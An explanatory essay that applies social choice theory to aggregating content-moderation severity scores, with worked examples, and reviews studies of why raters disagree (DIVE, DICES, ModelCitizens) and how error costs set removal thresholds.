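Almost every way of combining scores compares them across people. The mean treats a one-point rise from one rater as equal to a one-point rise from any other. The median and the strictest-rater rule depend on whose score is higher. Corrections for strictness adjust the scores first, so that such comparisons make sense.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgments into one, offers a precise way to state what these comparisons assume. A rule turns a table of everyone's scores into a single ranking, and that ranking should stay the same when the scores change in a way that is assumed to carry no information, such as adding 3 to every score one person entered. The less people's scales have in common, the more such changes there are, and the fewer rules keep the ranking the same under all of them.

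The economist Amartya Sen introduced this approach in 1970, and *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys its results. The theory is mostly about well-being, but d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers can represent other evaluations too. Here the numbers are severity scores, and the rankings run from most to least harmful.

### Levels and units

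Suppose two raters score three messages from 0 to 10.

| Message | Rater D | Rater E |
|---|---|---|
| Veiled threat | 2 | 8 |
| Slur | 4 | 7 |
| Crude joke | 5 | 3 |

Level comparability means that we can compare one person's score with another's. E's 8 for the threat would then be a more severe judgment than D's 5 for the joke. Unit comparability means that we can compare the sizes of changes in different people's scores. D's rise of 2 points from the threat to the slur would then outweigh E's fall of 1 point.

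Differences between scores can be comparable across people even when the levels are not, and vice versa. If D adds 5 to every score, D's scores become 7, 9 and 10. The differences between them stay the same, but D's score for the joke is now higher than E's score for the threat. If D's zero point is arbitrary, the levels of D's and E's scores can't be meaningfully compared.

Suppose instead that every score s, from both raters, becomes s²/10. D's scores are then 0.4, 1.6 and 2.5, and E's are 6.4, 4.9 and 0.9. All six scores stay in the same order, so comparisons of levels still hold. But D's rise from the threat to the slur is now 1.2 points and E's fall is 1.5, so the comparison of units has reversed.

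Whether the scales can be compared matters here because D and E rank the messages differently. If every rater scores one item above another, any reasonable rule should do the same, a condition called weak Pareto. When raters disagree only about thresholds, they all rank the items the same way, so weak Pareto determines the whole ranking even if their scales can't be compared. Comparability then affects only where the cut-off falls.

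### Shared units leave only the sum

Suppose that a point means the same amount for every rater but each rater's zero is arbitrary. Suppose also that the ranking ignores who gave which score (anonymity). D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the only rule that then satisfies weak Pareto is to rank items by the sum of their scores, which gives the same order as ranking by the mean.

Their short proof comes from the mathematician John Milnor. It starts with two items that have the same total from three raters, such as 2, 9 and 4 for one and 5, 3 and 7 for the other. Under anonymity, we can sort each item's scores. Because each rater's zero is arbitrary, we can also subtract the same number from a rater's scores for both items.

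| Step | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2, 9, 4 | 5, 3, 7 |
| Sort | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Subtract 2, 4 and 7 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sort | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

No step can change how the two items rank against each other, and the items end up identical, so they must have been tied from the start. The same procedure works for any two items with equal totals.

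If the first item's total is 3 points higher, subtracting 1 from each of its three scores gives a reduced version that ties with the second item. Every rater scores the original higher than the reduced version, so by weak Pareto the first item ranks above the second.

Anyone who thinks raters' zero points are arbitrary and wants to treat raters alike has to rank by the mean. A median of the raw scores would depend on those zero points. If raters need not be treated alike, weighted sums are also possible, so a platform could give some raters' scores more weight than others'.

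Adding up different people's severity scores requires shared units, and a platform rarely knows exactly how one person's units convert to another's. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, discusses Sen's idea of partial comparability. Sen's example is that Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if nobody can measure either amount. The cautious approach is to rank two options only if every plausible conversion between people's units gives the same ranking.

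In the example, suppose one of E's points is worth k of D's. The totals are 2 + 8k for the threat, 4 + 7k for the slur and 5 + 3k for the joke. The slur ranks above the joke whenever k is more than 0.25, and above the threat whenever k is less than 2. The threat ranks above the joke whenever k is more than 0.6. A platform that knows only that k is between 1/3 and 3 can rank the slur above the joke, but can't tell where the threat ranks. If it can narrow k to between 2/3 and 1.5, it can rank the slur first, the threat second and the joke third.

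Another way to get a common unit is to rescale each rater's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then add them. The slur comes first with 1.47, and the threat and the joke tie at 1. But as Kenneth Arrow objected, adding an irrelevant option can change the result. If both raters also score a harmless greeting at 0, the threat's total becomes 1.4 and the joke's 1.375, so the threat moves ahead of the joke although neither rater has changed their mind about either message.

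### Shared levels and a fixed rank

In the opposite case, everyone agrees what counts as higher on the scale, but the sizes of the steps mean nothing. Raters might all understand "very toxic" the same way without being able to say how much worse it is than "moderately toxic". The ranking must stay the same under any change that preserves the order of all the raters' scores taken together, such as replacing every score s with s²/10.

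The sum fails this test because it puts the slur above the threat by 11 to 10 on the original scores, but below it by 6.5 to 6.8 on the squared ones. The rules that pass depend almost entirely on one position in the order of scores. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, calls this the rank-dictatorship theorem. The theorem assumes anonymity and strong Pareto, which requires an item to rank higher if at least one rater scores it higher and none scores it lower. Under these assumptions, some fixed rank, such as the highest score or the third highest, decides the ranking whenever two items differ at that rank.

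With two raters, the proof is short. In sorted order, the threat has scores of 2 and 8, and the slur has 4 and 7, so the threat has both the lowest and the highest of the four scores. Leaving ties aside, the same pattern appears whenever one item has the higher top score and the other has the higher bottom score. Stretching the scale can turn any such set of four scores into any other, so the rule must decide all these cases the same way. It can't call them all ties, because the threat would then tie with the slur, and so would a message with scores of 3 and 8. The message and the threat would therefore tie with each other, but strong Pareto requires the message to rank higher. The rule must therefore always rank the item with the highest score above the other, or always rank it below.

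Kevin Roberts studied level comparability in *Possibility Theorems with Interpersonally Comparable Welfare Levels* (1980). Without anonymity, one person's level still decides each case, but which person decides can depend on identity as well as rank. Gevers added anonymity in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings* (1979), so that only rank determines who decides.

These are the quantile rules again. Each is a dictatorship of a fixed rank, which different raters can hold for different items. With five raters, the median always takes the third-highest score, and following the strictest rater always takes the highest. Moulin's theorem led to the same family of rules from the requirement that nobody gain by misreporting a threshold, so the case for quantiles doesn't rest on ordinal scales alone.

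### From a fixed rank to leximin

Under most quantile rules, a rater who sees no difference between two items can decide which of them ranks higher, which some people will find hard to accept. Suppose two raters score comment X at 3 and 8, and comment Y at 5 and 6. A third rater gives both comments the same score. If that score is 2, the medians are 3 for X and 5 for Y, so Y ranks as more harmful. If it is 9, the medians are 8 for X and 6 for Y, so X ranks as more harmful.

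Separability rules this out by requiring that such indifferent raters have no effect. d'Aspremont and Gevers report that, for three or more people on a common ordinal scale, leximin is the only rule that satisfies separability, strong Pareto, a weak symmetry condition and a minimal concern for equity. Leximin compares two outcomes by how the worst-off person does in each, then by the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on.

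For severity, the worst judgment is the highest score. Leximin therefore ranks comments by the strictest rater's score and breaks ties by the next-highest score. In the example, it ranks X above Y whatever the third rater enters. If that rater gives both comments a 9, the highest scores tie, and X still ranks above Y because its next-highest score is 8 and Y's is 6.

The equity condition requires that in at least one conflict between a worse-off and a better-off person, the worse-off person doesn't lose. Without it, the other conditions also allow the mirror-image rule, leximax, which would follow the most lenient rater here. The other conditions therefore narrow the choice to following the strictest or the most lenient rater, and choosing between them requires a moral argument about people who are badly off. As with maximin, though, the strictest rater may not be the person an item harms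 most.

### When nothing is comparable

If neither levels nor units are comparable, each rater's scores can be shifted and stretched separately without changing their meaning. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that any rule satisfying weak Pareto must then have a dictator, one rater whose order for two items prevails whenever that rater scores them differently. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. The result holds for rules that handle every possible set of scores, produce a full ranking of three or more items, and rank any two items using only the scores for those two.

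The result follows from the earlier case, where arbitrary zeros limit the rule to weighted sums. Suppose D and E both have some weight, they disagree about whether the slur or the threat is worse, and the combined ranking matches D's. Multiplying E's scores by a large enough number reverses that ranking. But we assumed that stretching a rater's scale carries no information, so it shouldn't change the ranking. Only one rater can therefore have any weight. If we also require anonymity, no rater can have any weight, and every item ties with every other.

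Comparing items two at a time by majority vote prevents any one rater from dictating the ranking, but the results can form a cycle. If one rater ranks three items X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, then majorities put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

Counting flags avoids both problems. A flag means that a rater scored an item above their own bar, so counting flags requires no comparison between people. The platform also doesn't have to rank items, because it decides only whether enough raters flagged each one. It can still rank items by their share of flags, but this breaks the rule that the ranking of two items should depend only on the scores for those two items.

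Majority vote, or any other rule that requires a set share of raters to flag an item, can therefore work even if the raters' scores can't be compared. Taking the median score requires some comparability, because it assumes that one rater's 6 is more severe than another's 5. Counting flags still involves a moral choice, because it gives strict and lenient raters' flags equal weight.

### What a shift does to each rule

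The theorems let us predict what happens to the rules' results when one rater starts scoring everything higher. Suppose raters A, B and C give comment X scores of 1, 6 and 8, and comment Y scores of 5, 4 and 7. Rater A then adds 4 to both of their own scores.

| Comment | Mean | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, original scores | 5.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Y, original scores | 5.3 | 5 | 7 |
| X, after A's shift | 6.3 | 6 | 8 |
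| Y, after A's shift | 6.7 | 7 | 9 |

Y ranks above X by the mean both before and after the shift. By the median and by the highest score, X ranks first before the shift and Y ranks first after it. As long as the same people rate every item, a constant shift adds the same amount to each item's mean, so it can't change the order of the means.

The mean is no safer than the others when the cut-off is fixed. If the platform acts at a mean of 6, it leaves both comments up before the shift and acts on both after it.

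Even when raters disagree only about thresholds, a shift in one rater's scores can change the severity at which a rule acts. The next table shows that severity for each rule when one of the five earlier raters, whose thresholds are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, scores everything a point higher.

| Who scores a point higher | Strictest rater | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Rater with threshold 2 | 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
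| Rater with threshold 5 | 2 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Rater with threshold 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Everybody | 1 | 4 | 4.2 |

With five raters, the mean moves by a fifth of any one rater's shift. Most individual shifts don't move the median, but when the middle rater shifts, the median moves by the same amount until another rater becomes the middle one. If many raters' scores are close together near the middle, even that shift would barely move the median. No rule for combining scores protects against error if all the raters shift together.

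### From a ranking to a cut-off

More rules become possible if levels and units are both comparable. One of Roberts's examples, which d'Aspremont describes, is a blend of the mean and the worst-off person's level. For severity scores, the blend is

(1 − α) × mean + α × highest score

where α is between 0 and 1. For the item at severity 5.1, whose five scores have a mean of 4.9 and a maximum of 8.1, an α of 0.25 gives 5.7. The platform can thus give the strictest rater extra influence without letting that person decide alone. Dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging also needs both kinds of comparability, since the platform has to sort the scores and then add them.

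Even with this much comparability, we can't tell where harm begins. Roberts points out that adding the same constant to everyone's well-being changes no comparison of levels or differences, so a rule based on those comparisons can't distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches. Likewise, we can't tell whether a day's comments are all harmless or all vicious by comparing raters' scores with one another. We would need a fixed reference point that means the same thing for everyone. In work on well-being it might be a poverty line, and in moderation it would be the severity at which an item counts as harmful, which is what the raters disagree about.

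A platform can avoid this problem by asking each rater for their own bar and averaging how far the item is above or below it. Suppose the bars of A, B and C are 3, 6 and 6. Comment Y, with scores of 5, 4 and 7, is 2 points above A's bar, 2 below B's and 1 above C's, for an average of a third of a point above. If A then scores everything 4 points higher and also moves the bar from 3 to 7, the average stays the same. This method requires only that a point represent the same difference in severity for every rater. It removes the part of a shift that affects a rater's scores and bar equally, and keeps any difference in how much harm the rater tolerates.

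### Fixing the scale in advance

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) rejects the idea that limits on measurement determine which rules are acceptable. If everyone's well-being numbers double, people may be twice as well off, or someone may have halved the unit. The standard conditions require the same ranking in both cases, even though only the second is just a change of notation.

The same objection applies to rater A. If A's scores rose by 4 because of a new habit, the ranking of the two comments shouldn't change, and ranking by the mean correctly leaves it unchanged. But if A now considers both comments far more harmful, A finds Y worse than anyone finds X. A platform that follows its strictest rater would then have a reason to put Y first. The theorem about sums treats the two explanations alike because it assumes that only differences matter.

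Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, makes a similar point with money. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of 1 and 5 dollars are the same as incomes of 100 and 500 yen, although the second pair of numbers is larger. Fixing the unit and the zero point makes many more rules available. For severity, these would include rules that give more weight to a step from 8 to 9 than to a step from 2 to 3.

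If raters follow a written scale such as Microsoft's, one rater's 4 means less severe harm than another's 6. The scale's examples give less reason to think that the step from 2 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 6. A good written scale therefore supports using the median more directly than using the mean, which depends on the size of the steps.

Someone still has to decide how the scales compare, and the raters may disagree about that too. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studied how to merge people's conflicting views about these comparisons into one set. If the comparisons involve only levels and differences, then under mild conditions one person's view must prevail. So a platform can't avoid deciding how the scales compare by having its raters vote on how to convert their scores.

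### Scores about harm to other people

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1976), an early paper on these theorems, covers a planner's judgments about social welfare and excludes committee decisions. A panel of raters is closer to a committee. The planner takes everyone's evaluations as given, but raters can misread an item or exaggerate.

The meaning of a sum also depends on whose harm the scores describe. If a post insults five people and each reports how much it hurt them, the sum measures their total hurt, and a post that hurts ten people can be worse than one that hurts five. If someone posts a woman's address and five raters each estimate the harm to her, adding their scores counts her harm five times. The mean avoids this, but it then estimates one person's harm rather than balancing the interests of several people.

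Most annotation tasks mix harm to the rater with the rater's estimate of harm to others. A rater may be upset by a comment and also worry about its effect on other people, and a single score doesn't show how much of it comes from each. If a platform asked about them separately, it could add up the harm people report to themselves and average their estimates of the harm to others.

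## Whether a lower threshold reflects knowledge, values or error

Even when raters' scores can be compared, a platform still has to decide how much a strict rater's flag should count. If one rater flags a message that four others would leave up, that rater may know something the others don't, may think people should put up with less, or may have made a mistake. These explanations lead to different predictions and support different aggregation rules.

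| Why the rater is strict | What we should then see | Rules this favors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strictness tracks exposure to the harm and is greatest where the rater is the target | Extra weight for exposed people, such as jury seats or a vote within their group |
| Values | Strictness is stable and survives discussion | The median or another quantile, or personal settings |
| Error | Strictness shifts with the order of items, fatigue or the mix of items | Averaging many raters, or correcting their scores first |

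Discussion is a better test than stability of whether a rater's strictness reflects values, because knowledge and response habits can be just as stable as values. Suppose the strict rater explains that a number in the message is a coded threat. If the rater is right, the others should start flagging such messages too. If the rater misread the number, the rater should withdraw the flag. If everyone already understands the message and they disagree about what people should tolerate, neither side's ratings should change much.

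### Harm to oneself and harm to others

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. They recruited 637 raters, spread evenly across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rater saw about 50 images and scored each one from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The researchers favored images that had divided trained raters, so DIVE probably contains more disagreement than ordinary material would.

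Differences between groups were small. A woman's score for harm to herself had a 0.55 probability of being higher than a man's, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. For harm to others, the two figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, report the average scores in a companion study of the same raters.

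| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

These averages suggest that a general habit of giving high scores can't fully explain the differences between groups. Such a habit among Black raters should have raised their scores above White raters' by about the same amount for both kinds of harm, but the gap was 0.39 points for harm to self and only 0.19 for harm to others. Between women and men, the gaps were 0.21 and 0.08. For harm to self, a general habit could therefore explain at most about half of the gap between Black and White raters and two-fifths of the gap between women and men.

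The averages also count against an explanation based on error. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the project's data, reports that White women often justified their scores by the effect an image might have on other people. The paper suggests that this may lead to overestimates of harm and help explain why women score images higher. If this were the main reason, the gap between women and men should be largest for ratings of harm to others, but it is smallest there.

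If a lower threshold reflects knowledge, people should be strictest about images of their own group. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the 350 sexual or gender-related images. Women's two scores were still closer together than men's, by 0.140 points compared with 0.155 when all images were included. Removing the 200 images about race or nationality also barely changed the difference between White and non-White raters. The researchers concluded that seeing one's own identity depicted was not the main cause.

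This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation. The test compared the difference between each group's two scores, which stays the same if both scores rise or fall by the same amount. A woman's experience of violence could also affect how she judges an image that has nothing to do with gender.

### When the target is more lenient

Some individual items fit the knowledge explanation much better. In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the AI system replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 70% of the 23 Black raters considered this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive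 to lynching.

They chose that conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, ethnicity alone made no clear difference to safety ratings once they held gender, age and education constant. But Indigenous raters did respond more strongly to severity. Their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when experts considered it extreme, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. In signal detection terms, this looks more like higher sensitivity, which better knowledge should produce, than a stricter criterion. However, only 10 raters were Indigenous, and they came from very different peoples.

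*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) directly compared ratings by members of targeted groups with ratings by outsiders. The study used 6,822 posts about eight groups. The posts were based on machine-written statements, and many appeared within an AI-written conversation. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group, from 1 to 5. Ratings above 3 counted as toxic.

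Group members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when only group members consider the post toxic, and "amplified harm" when only outsiders do. Outsiders were more lenient than members about posts on Asian people, but stricter about posts on Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For posts on Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, missed and amplified harm were more evenly balanced.

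The direction of these differences is more informative than their total number, because panels can differ by chance. If 40% of people would flag a post, two panels of three people drawn from the same pool would reach different majority verdicts 46% of the time. But chance alone should produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm.

Following the strictest rater would therefore often mean following someone outside the targeted group. Suvarna and colleagues recommend using that group's ratings as the standard, which would make a platform more lenient about posts on women and stricter about posts on Asian people. Knowledge can support either change, because members of a group may recognize an insult that outsiders miss, or know that the group has reclaimed a word that outsiders take for a slur.

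In DIVE, by contrast, women and Black raters were stricter. This conflict may arise partly because the studies asked different questions. DIVE's raters reported their own reactions, while outsiders in ModelCitizens had to guess how a post would affect someone else. Every group in DIVE expected the images to harm others more than themselves, so people's guesses about harm to others may tend to be high.

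Exposure to harassment also seems to affect targets and bystanders differently. In Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey, people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic. Homan and colleagues point out that people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic. They may have got used to abuse, or people who rarely find comments toxic may spend more time where abuse is common.

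Raters sometimes know about harms that mainly affect themselves. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) gives the example of pregnancy loss, which affects 10–20% of known pregnancies and can make ordinary pictures of babies painful. A person who flags such a picture may be right that it harms them. That is a strong reason to let that person hide such pictures, but a weak reason to remove the pictures for everyone.

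### Strictness without exposure

People can be strict about harms they have never encountered if their strictness expresses a value. In a small survey, *Perceptions of YouTube's political influence* (2020), 24 people said they had encountered no harmful content on YouTube, but 22 of them still wanted some kinds of it banned. The study suggests that they may have rejected such content on principle, and that some may have seen false news without recognizing it.

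Wang and colleagues analyzed 5,372 comments by DIVE raters and found that those appealing to care, equality or purity (a moral concern linked to disgust) went with higher harm scores. Raters may be strict because they hold these values, or they may use moral language to explain a score they had already chosen.

The measurement was also rough. GPT-4o, an AI model, identified the values in each comment, and when the researchers tested it on posts that trained people had labelled, it found only 42% of the appeals to care and 20% of the appeals to purity.

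Direct evidence on whether strictness survives discussion comes from studies of moral judgment rather than harm ratings. In *Just wrong?*, which includes studies of non-Western samples, participants judged scenarios such as cannibalism, discussed them and then judged them again. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the share who called the act wrong changed by less than five percentage points. In the other, it fell from 30% to 19%. The share can stay stable even when individuals change their minds, if they do so in opposite directions. Convictions about cannibalism are also probably firmer than opinions about a petty insult.

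Many disagreements about online comments may be easier to settle than disagreements about basic moral principles, since the ToxiREX annotators thought few of their own disagreements were irreconcilable.

### Thresholds that move

Error can move a rater's threshold even when the rater's values and knowledge stay the same. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues reported that people widen a category as clear examples of it become rarer. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. Participants also came to judge milder faces as threatening and milder research proposals as unethical when clear examples of those became rare. The effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, persisted with the dots even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

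Citing Levari's work, *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* lists falling rates of harm among the proposed causes of concept creep. The same effect could occur in moderation. If a filter removes the worst comments before raters see them, the raters may start flagging milder ones. If the platform then retrains the filter on those flags, the filter becomes stricter, and the raters' next batch is milder still.

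Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. A moderator who has dealt with every threat, for example, can sensibly turn to insults. But it is an error if the moderator's job is to apply the same standard every week, because how an insult is treated then depends on how many threats arrived that week.

A platform could test how much this matters by showing people different mixes of content and then asking them all to rate the same posts. Such experiments are feasible at a large scale. In a trial with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95% compared with a control group (*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026)). The trial measured users' behavior on the site, which is only an indirect guide to their thresholds.

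Feeling threatened may also lower a rater's threshold. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, participants saw televisions and telephones and judged which kind of factory they were visiting. Participants under threat needed a smaller share of televisions than the control group to conclude that they were in a television factory, but only when that factory was the undesirable one. This suggests that a threatened rater might flag an ambiguous message they would normally let pass, though judging a factory is very different from judging harm.

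These errors are unlikely to explain the group differences in DIVE. The researchers randomly divided the images among the raters in each demographic combination, so every group had a similar mix and order on average. Fatigue would matter only if it affected some groups more than others. But these errors could still cause differences between individuals, and some groups may have seen more abuse than others before the study.

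The comments that Wang and colleagues studied show other mistakes. Some raters mistook red paint for blood or read a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt, although the instructions were to concentrate on the image. Correcting a rater's average strictness wouldn't fix these mistakes, because they affect only particular images.

Removing unreliable raters is hard because someone with unusual values can resemble someone who makes many mistakes. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly or took an unusual amount of time. They checked the suspicious cases by hand and excluded 31 raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *DICES Dataset* that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

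A platform can check whether a rater's threshold shifts by showing the same few messages at the start, middle and end of the rater's work. Anchoring vignettes can serve as these repeated messages. If a rater's scores for them rise steadily, the threshold is shifting, and a single correction for the whole session would not account for the change.

### How much is a shift and how much a different ranking

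Knowledge, values and error can each make a group stricter about every kind of harm, or stricter about some kinds and more lenient about others. Correcting for strictness or using a different quantile can deal only with a group that is stricter about everything.

The gender difference in DIVE looks mostly like a difference in threshold. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five women and five men, and the women flagged most of the images the men flagged, plus 9 to 14 others of each type (biased, violent and sexually explicit).

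Ethnic differences depended more on the type of image. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that everyone else's panels considered safe. White raters showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction, not flagging 17 biased images that the others flagged. Biased images made up 45% of the dataset, so a general shift in threshold would also produce more of these cases among them. But Black raters also agreed with one another more than with other groups, by a ratio of 1.12, which a shift alone doesn't explain. Mishra and colleagues' figures for Black raters give the same ratio, probably because both teams used these ratings, so the two results shouldn't count as separate evidence.

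The best overview comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and their countries. They sorted raters into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, and fitted models of this form:

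rating = base + culture + demographics + rater + item + error

Adding culture improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for demographics. But across all eight it reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only 4.6% on average. Most of the variation in strictness was between people from the same cultural zone and demographic groups, so a platform can't tell much about a rater's threshold from their background.

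This model adds the same amount to every rating by people from one zone, so it can't show whether cultures rank items differently. A second analysis comes closer to showing this. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people lean toward traditional or secular values, and toward survival or self-expression. They looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. About 10% of items in most of the datasets met this test, or about 3% when the researchers required more certainty.

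If the quadrants differed only in their thresholds, only the strictest quadrant would ever flag an item alone. The next table shows how often this held in the four largest datasets in the analysis. D3 and CREHate contain offensive or toxic text, and DICES-990 is a larger set of DICES conversations, rated by people in the United States and India.

| Dataset | Quadrants compared | Items flagged by one quadrant alone | Share from the quadrant that did so most |
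|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 2 | 130 | 82% |
| DIVE | 4 | 123 | 69% |
| D3 | 4 | 485 | 60% |
| CREHate | 3 | 174 | 53% |

In every dataset, one quadrant accounts for more than half of the items, which suggests a real difference in strictness. But between 18% and 47% of the items come from the other quadrants. Some of those items must be noise, because as few as three raters could represent a quadrant. The leading quadrant's share may also be too high if it had more raters, since a larger panel makes it easier to be confident about a majority.

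Other cases look like real differences in ranking. None of eight raters from countries with secular, self-expression values objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, while all five from countries with traditional, self-expression values did. When another post praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality, 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries considered it harmful, compared with one of five from countries with secular, survival values. Raters from secular, self-expression countries were therefore more lenient than the comparison group about the church comment but stricter about the Uganda post, though the comparison group was different each time.

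Experts are also stricter than ordinary raters in some cases and more lenient in others. For the 350 DICES conversations that came with expert labels, Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert called 30% unsafe when most of the crowd considered them safe, while the reverse happened for 4%. In DIVE, however, trained policy raters often missed biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful.

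The clearest evidence of different rankings comes from *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content on Facebook. Each person saw 33 types and said how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers then rescaled each person's answers to the same range, which removed most differences in overall strictness and left mainly each person's ordering of the harms and the distances between them.

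No two countries ranked the types in the same order. Correlations between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Countries agreed most about the mildest and most severe types and least about those in between. For 18 of the 66 types, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart. Sexualized content involving minors and depictions of self-injury each had a gap of 45 places.

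The largest gaps exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because each is the difference between the two most extreme of eight countries. Each type also received only about 100 ratings per country, and small differences in score can move a type many places in the middle of the list. Even so, the patterns were often distinctive. Raters in Vietnam and Indonesia ranked selling marijuana as relatively severe, while those in Brazil and the United States ranked it as relatively mild.

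Lowering the threshold for Brazil would make a platform act on more posts about marijuana, but also on more of everything else, and Brazilians would still consider the marijuana posts milder than many of the others. To follow each country's judgments, the platform would need a separate threshold for each type of harm in each country. Even then, countries would rank some posts within a type differently, such as the comments about the church and about Uganda.

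## What wrong removals and missed harms cost

Even when a platform knows why its raters disagree, it still has to decide whether it is worse to remove a harmless post, which hurts its author, or to leave up a harmful one, which hurts other people. How much worse one mistake is than the other helps determine where the line should be, but the calculation depends on whether the raters disagree about a fact or about values.

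### When the raters disagree about a fact

Suppose a post contains a number that may be a coded threat, and p is the probability that it is one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of missing a real threat. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_wrong, where c_wrong is the cost of removing a harmless post. Removal is therefore cheaper when

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss)

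If missing a harmful post is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, the cut-off for removal is a probability of harm of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the platform should remove some posts that are probably harmless. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5.

The share of raters who flag a post can be a poor estimate of p. Suppose ten raters each flag a real threat 60% of the time and a harmless post 20% of the time, independently of one another. The probability that a post is a threat depends on both the flags and how common threats are. The table compares a queue of suspicious posts, 10% of which are threats, with a general stream in which 0.29% are. The lower figure comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, in which Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of tweets that were hateful on one day in September 2022.

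| Flags out of ten | Probability of a threat, suspicious queue | Probability of a threat, general stream |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 46% | 2% |
| 6 | 84% | 12% |

With a cut-off of 0.1, a post needs four flags in the queue and six in the general stream. Three flags out of ten, a share of 0.3, make a threat less likely than it was before anyone rated the post, because a real threat would get six flags on average. To convert shares into probabilities, a platform has to investigate a sample of posts at each share and count how many were threats.

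### When the raters hold different values

Suppose 30% of raters flag a petty insult that everyone understands. Further investigation couldn't show whether the 30% are right, because they draw the line at a lower severity than the others. Any common line will be too high for some raters and too low for others, so the platform can only try to limit the total harm from these mismatches.

Let each unit by which the line is above a rater's threshold cost a, because the platform leaves up material that this rater considers harmful. Let each unit by which it is below a rater's threshold cost b, because the platform removes material that this rater would allow. Raising the line slightly adds a cost of a for each rater whose threshold is below it and saves b for each rater whose threshold is above it. If a share q of the thresholds are below the line, these effects balance when aq = b(1 − q), or

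q = b / (a + b)

The total cost is therefore lowest at the b/(a + b) quantile of the thresholds. The next table shows the total cost when b is 1 for the five raters with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

| Line | Total cost if a = 1 | Total cost if a = 3 | Total cost if a = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | **16** |
| 4 | 10 | **14** | 26 |
| 5 | **9** | 17 | 41 |
| 6 | 10 | 24 | 66 |
| 9 | 19 | 57 | 171 |

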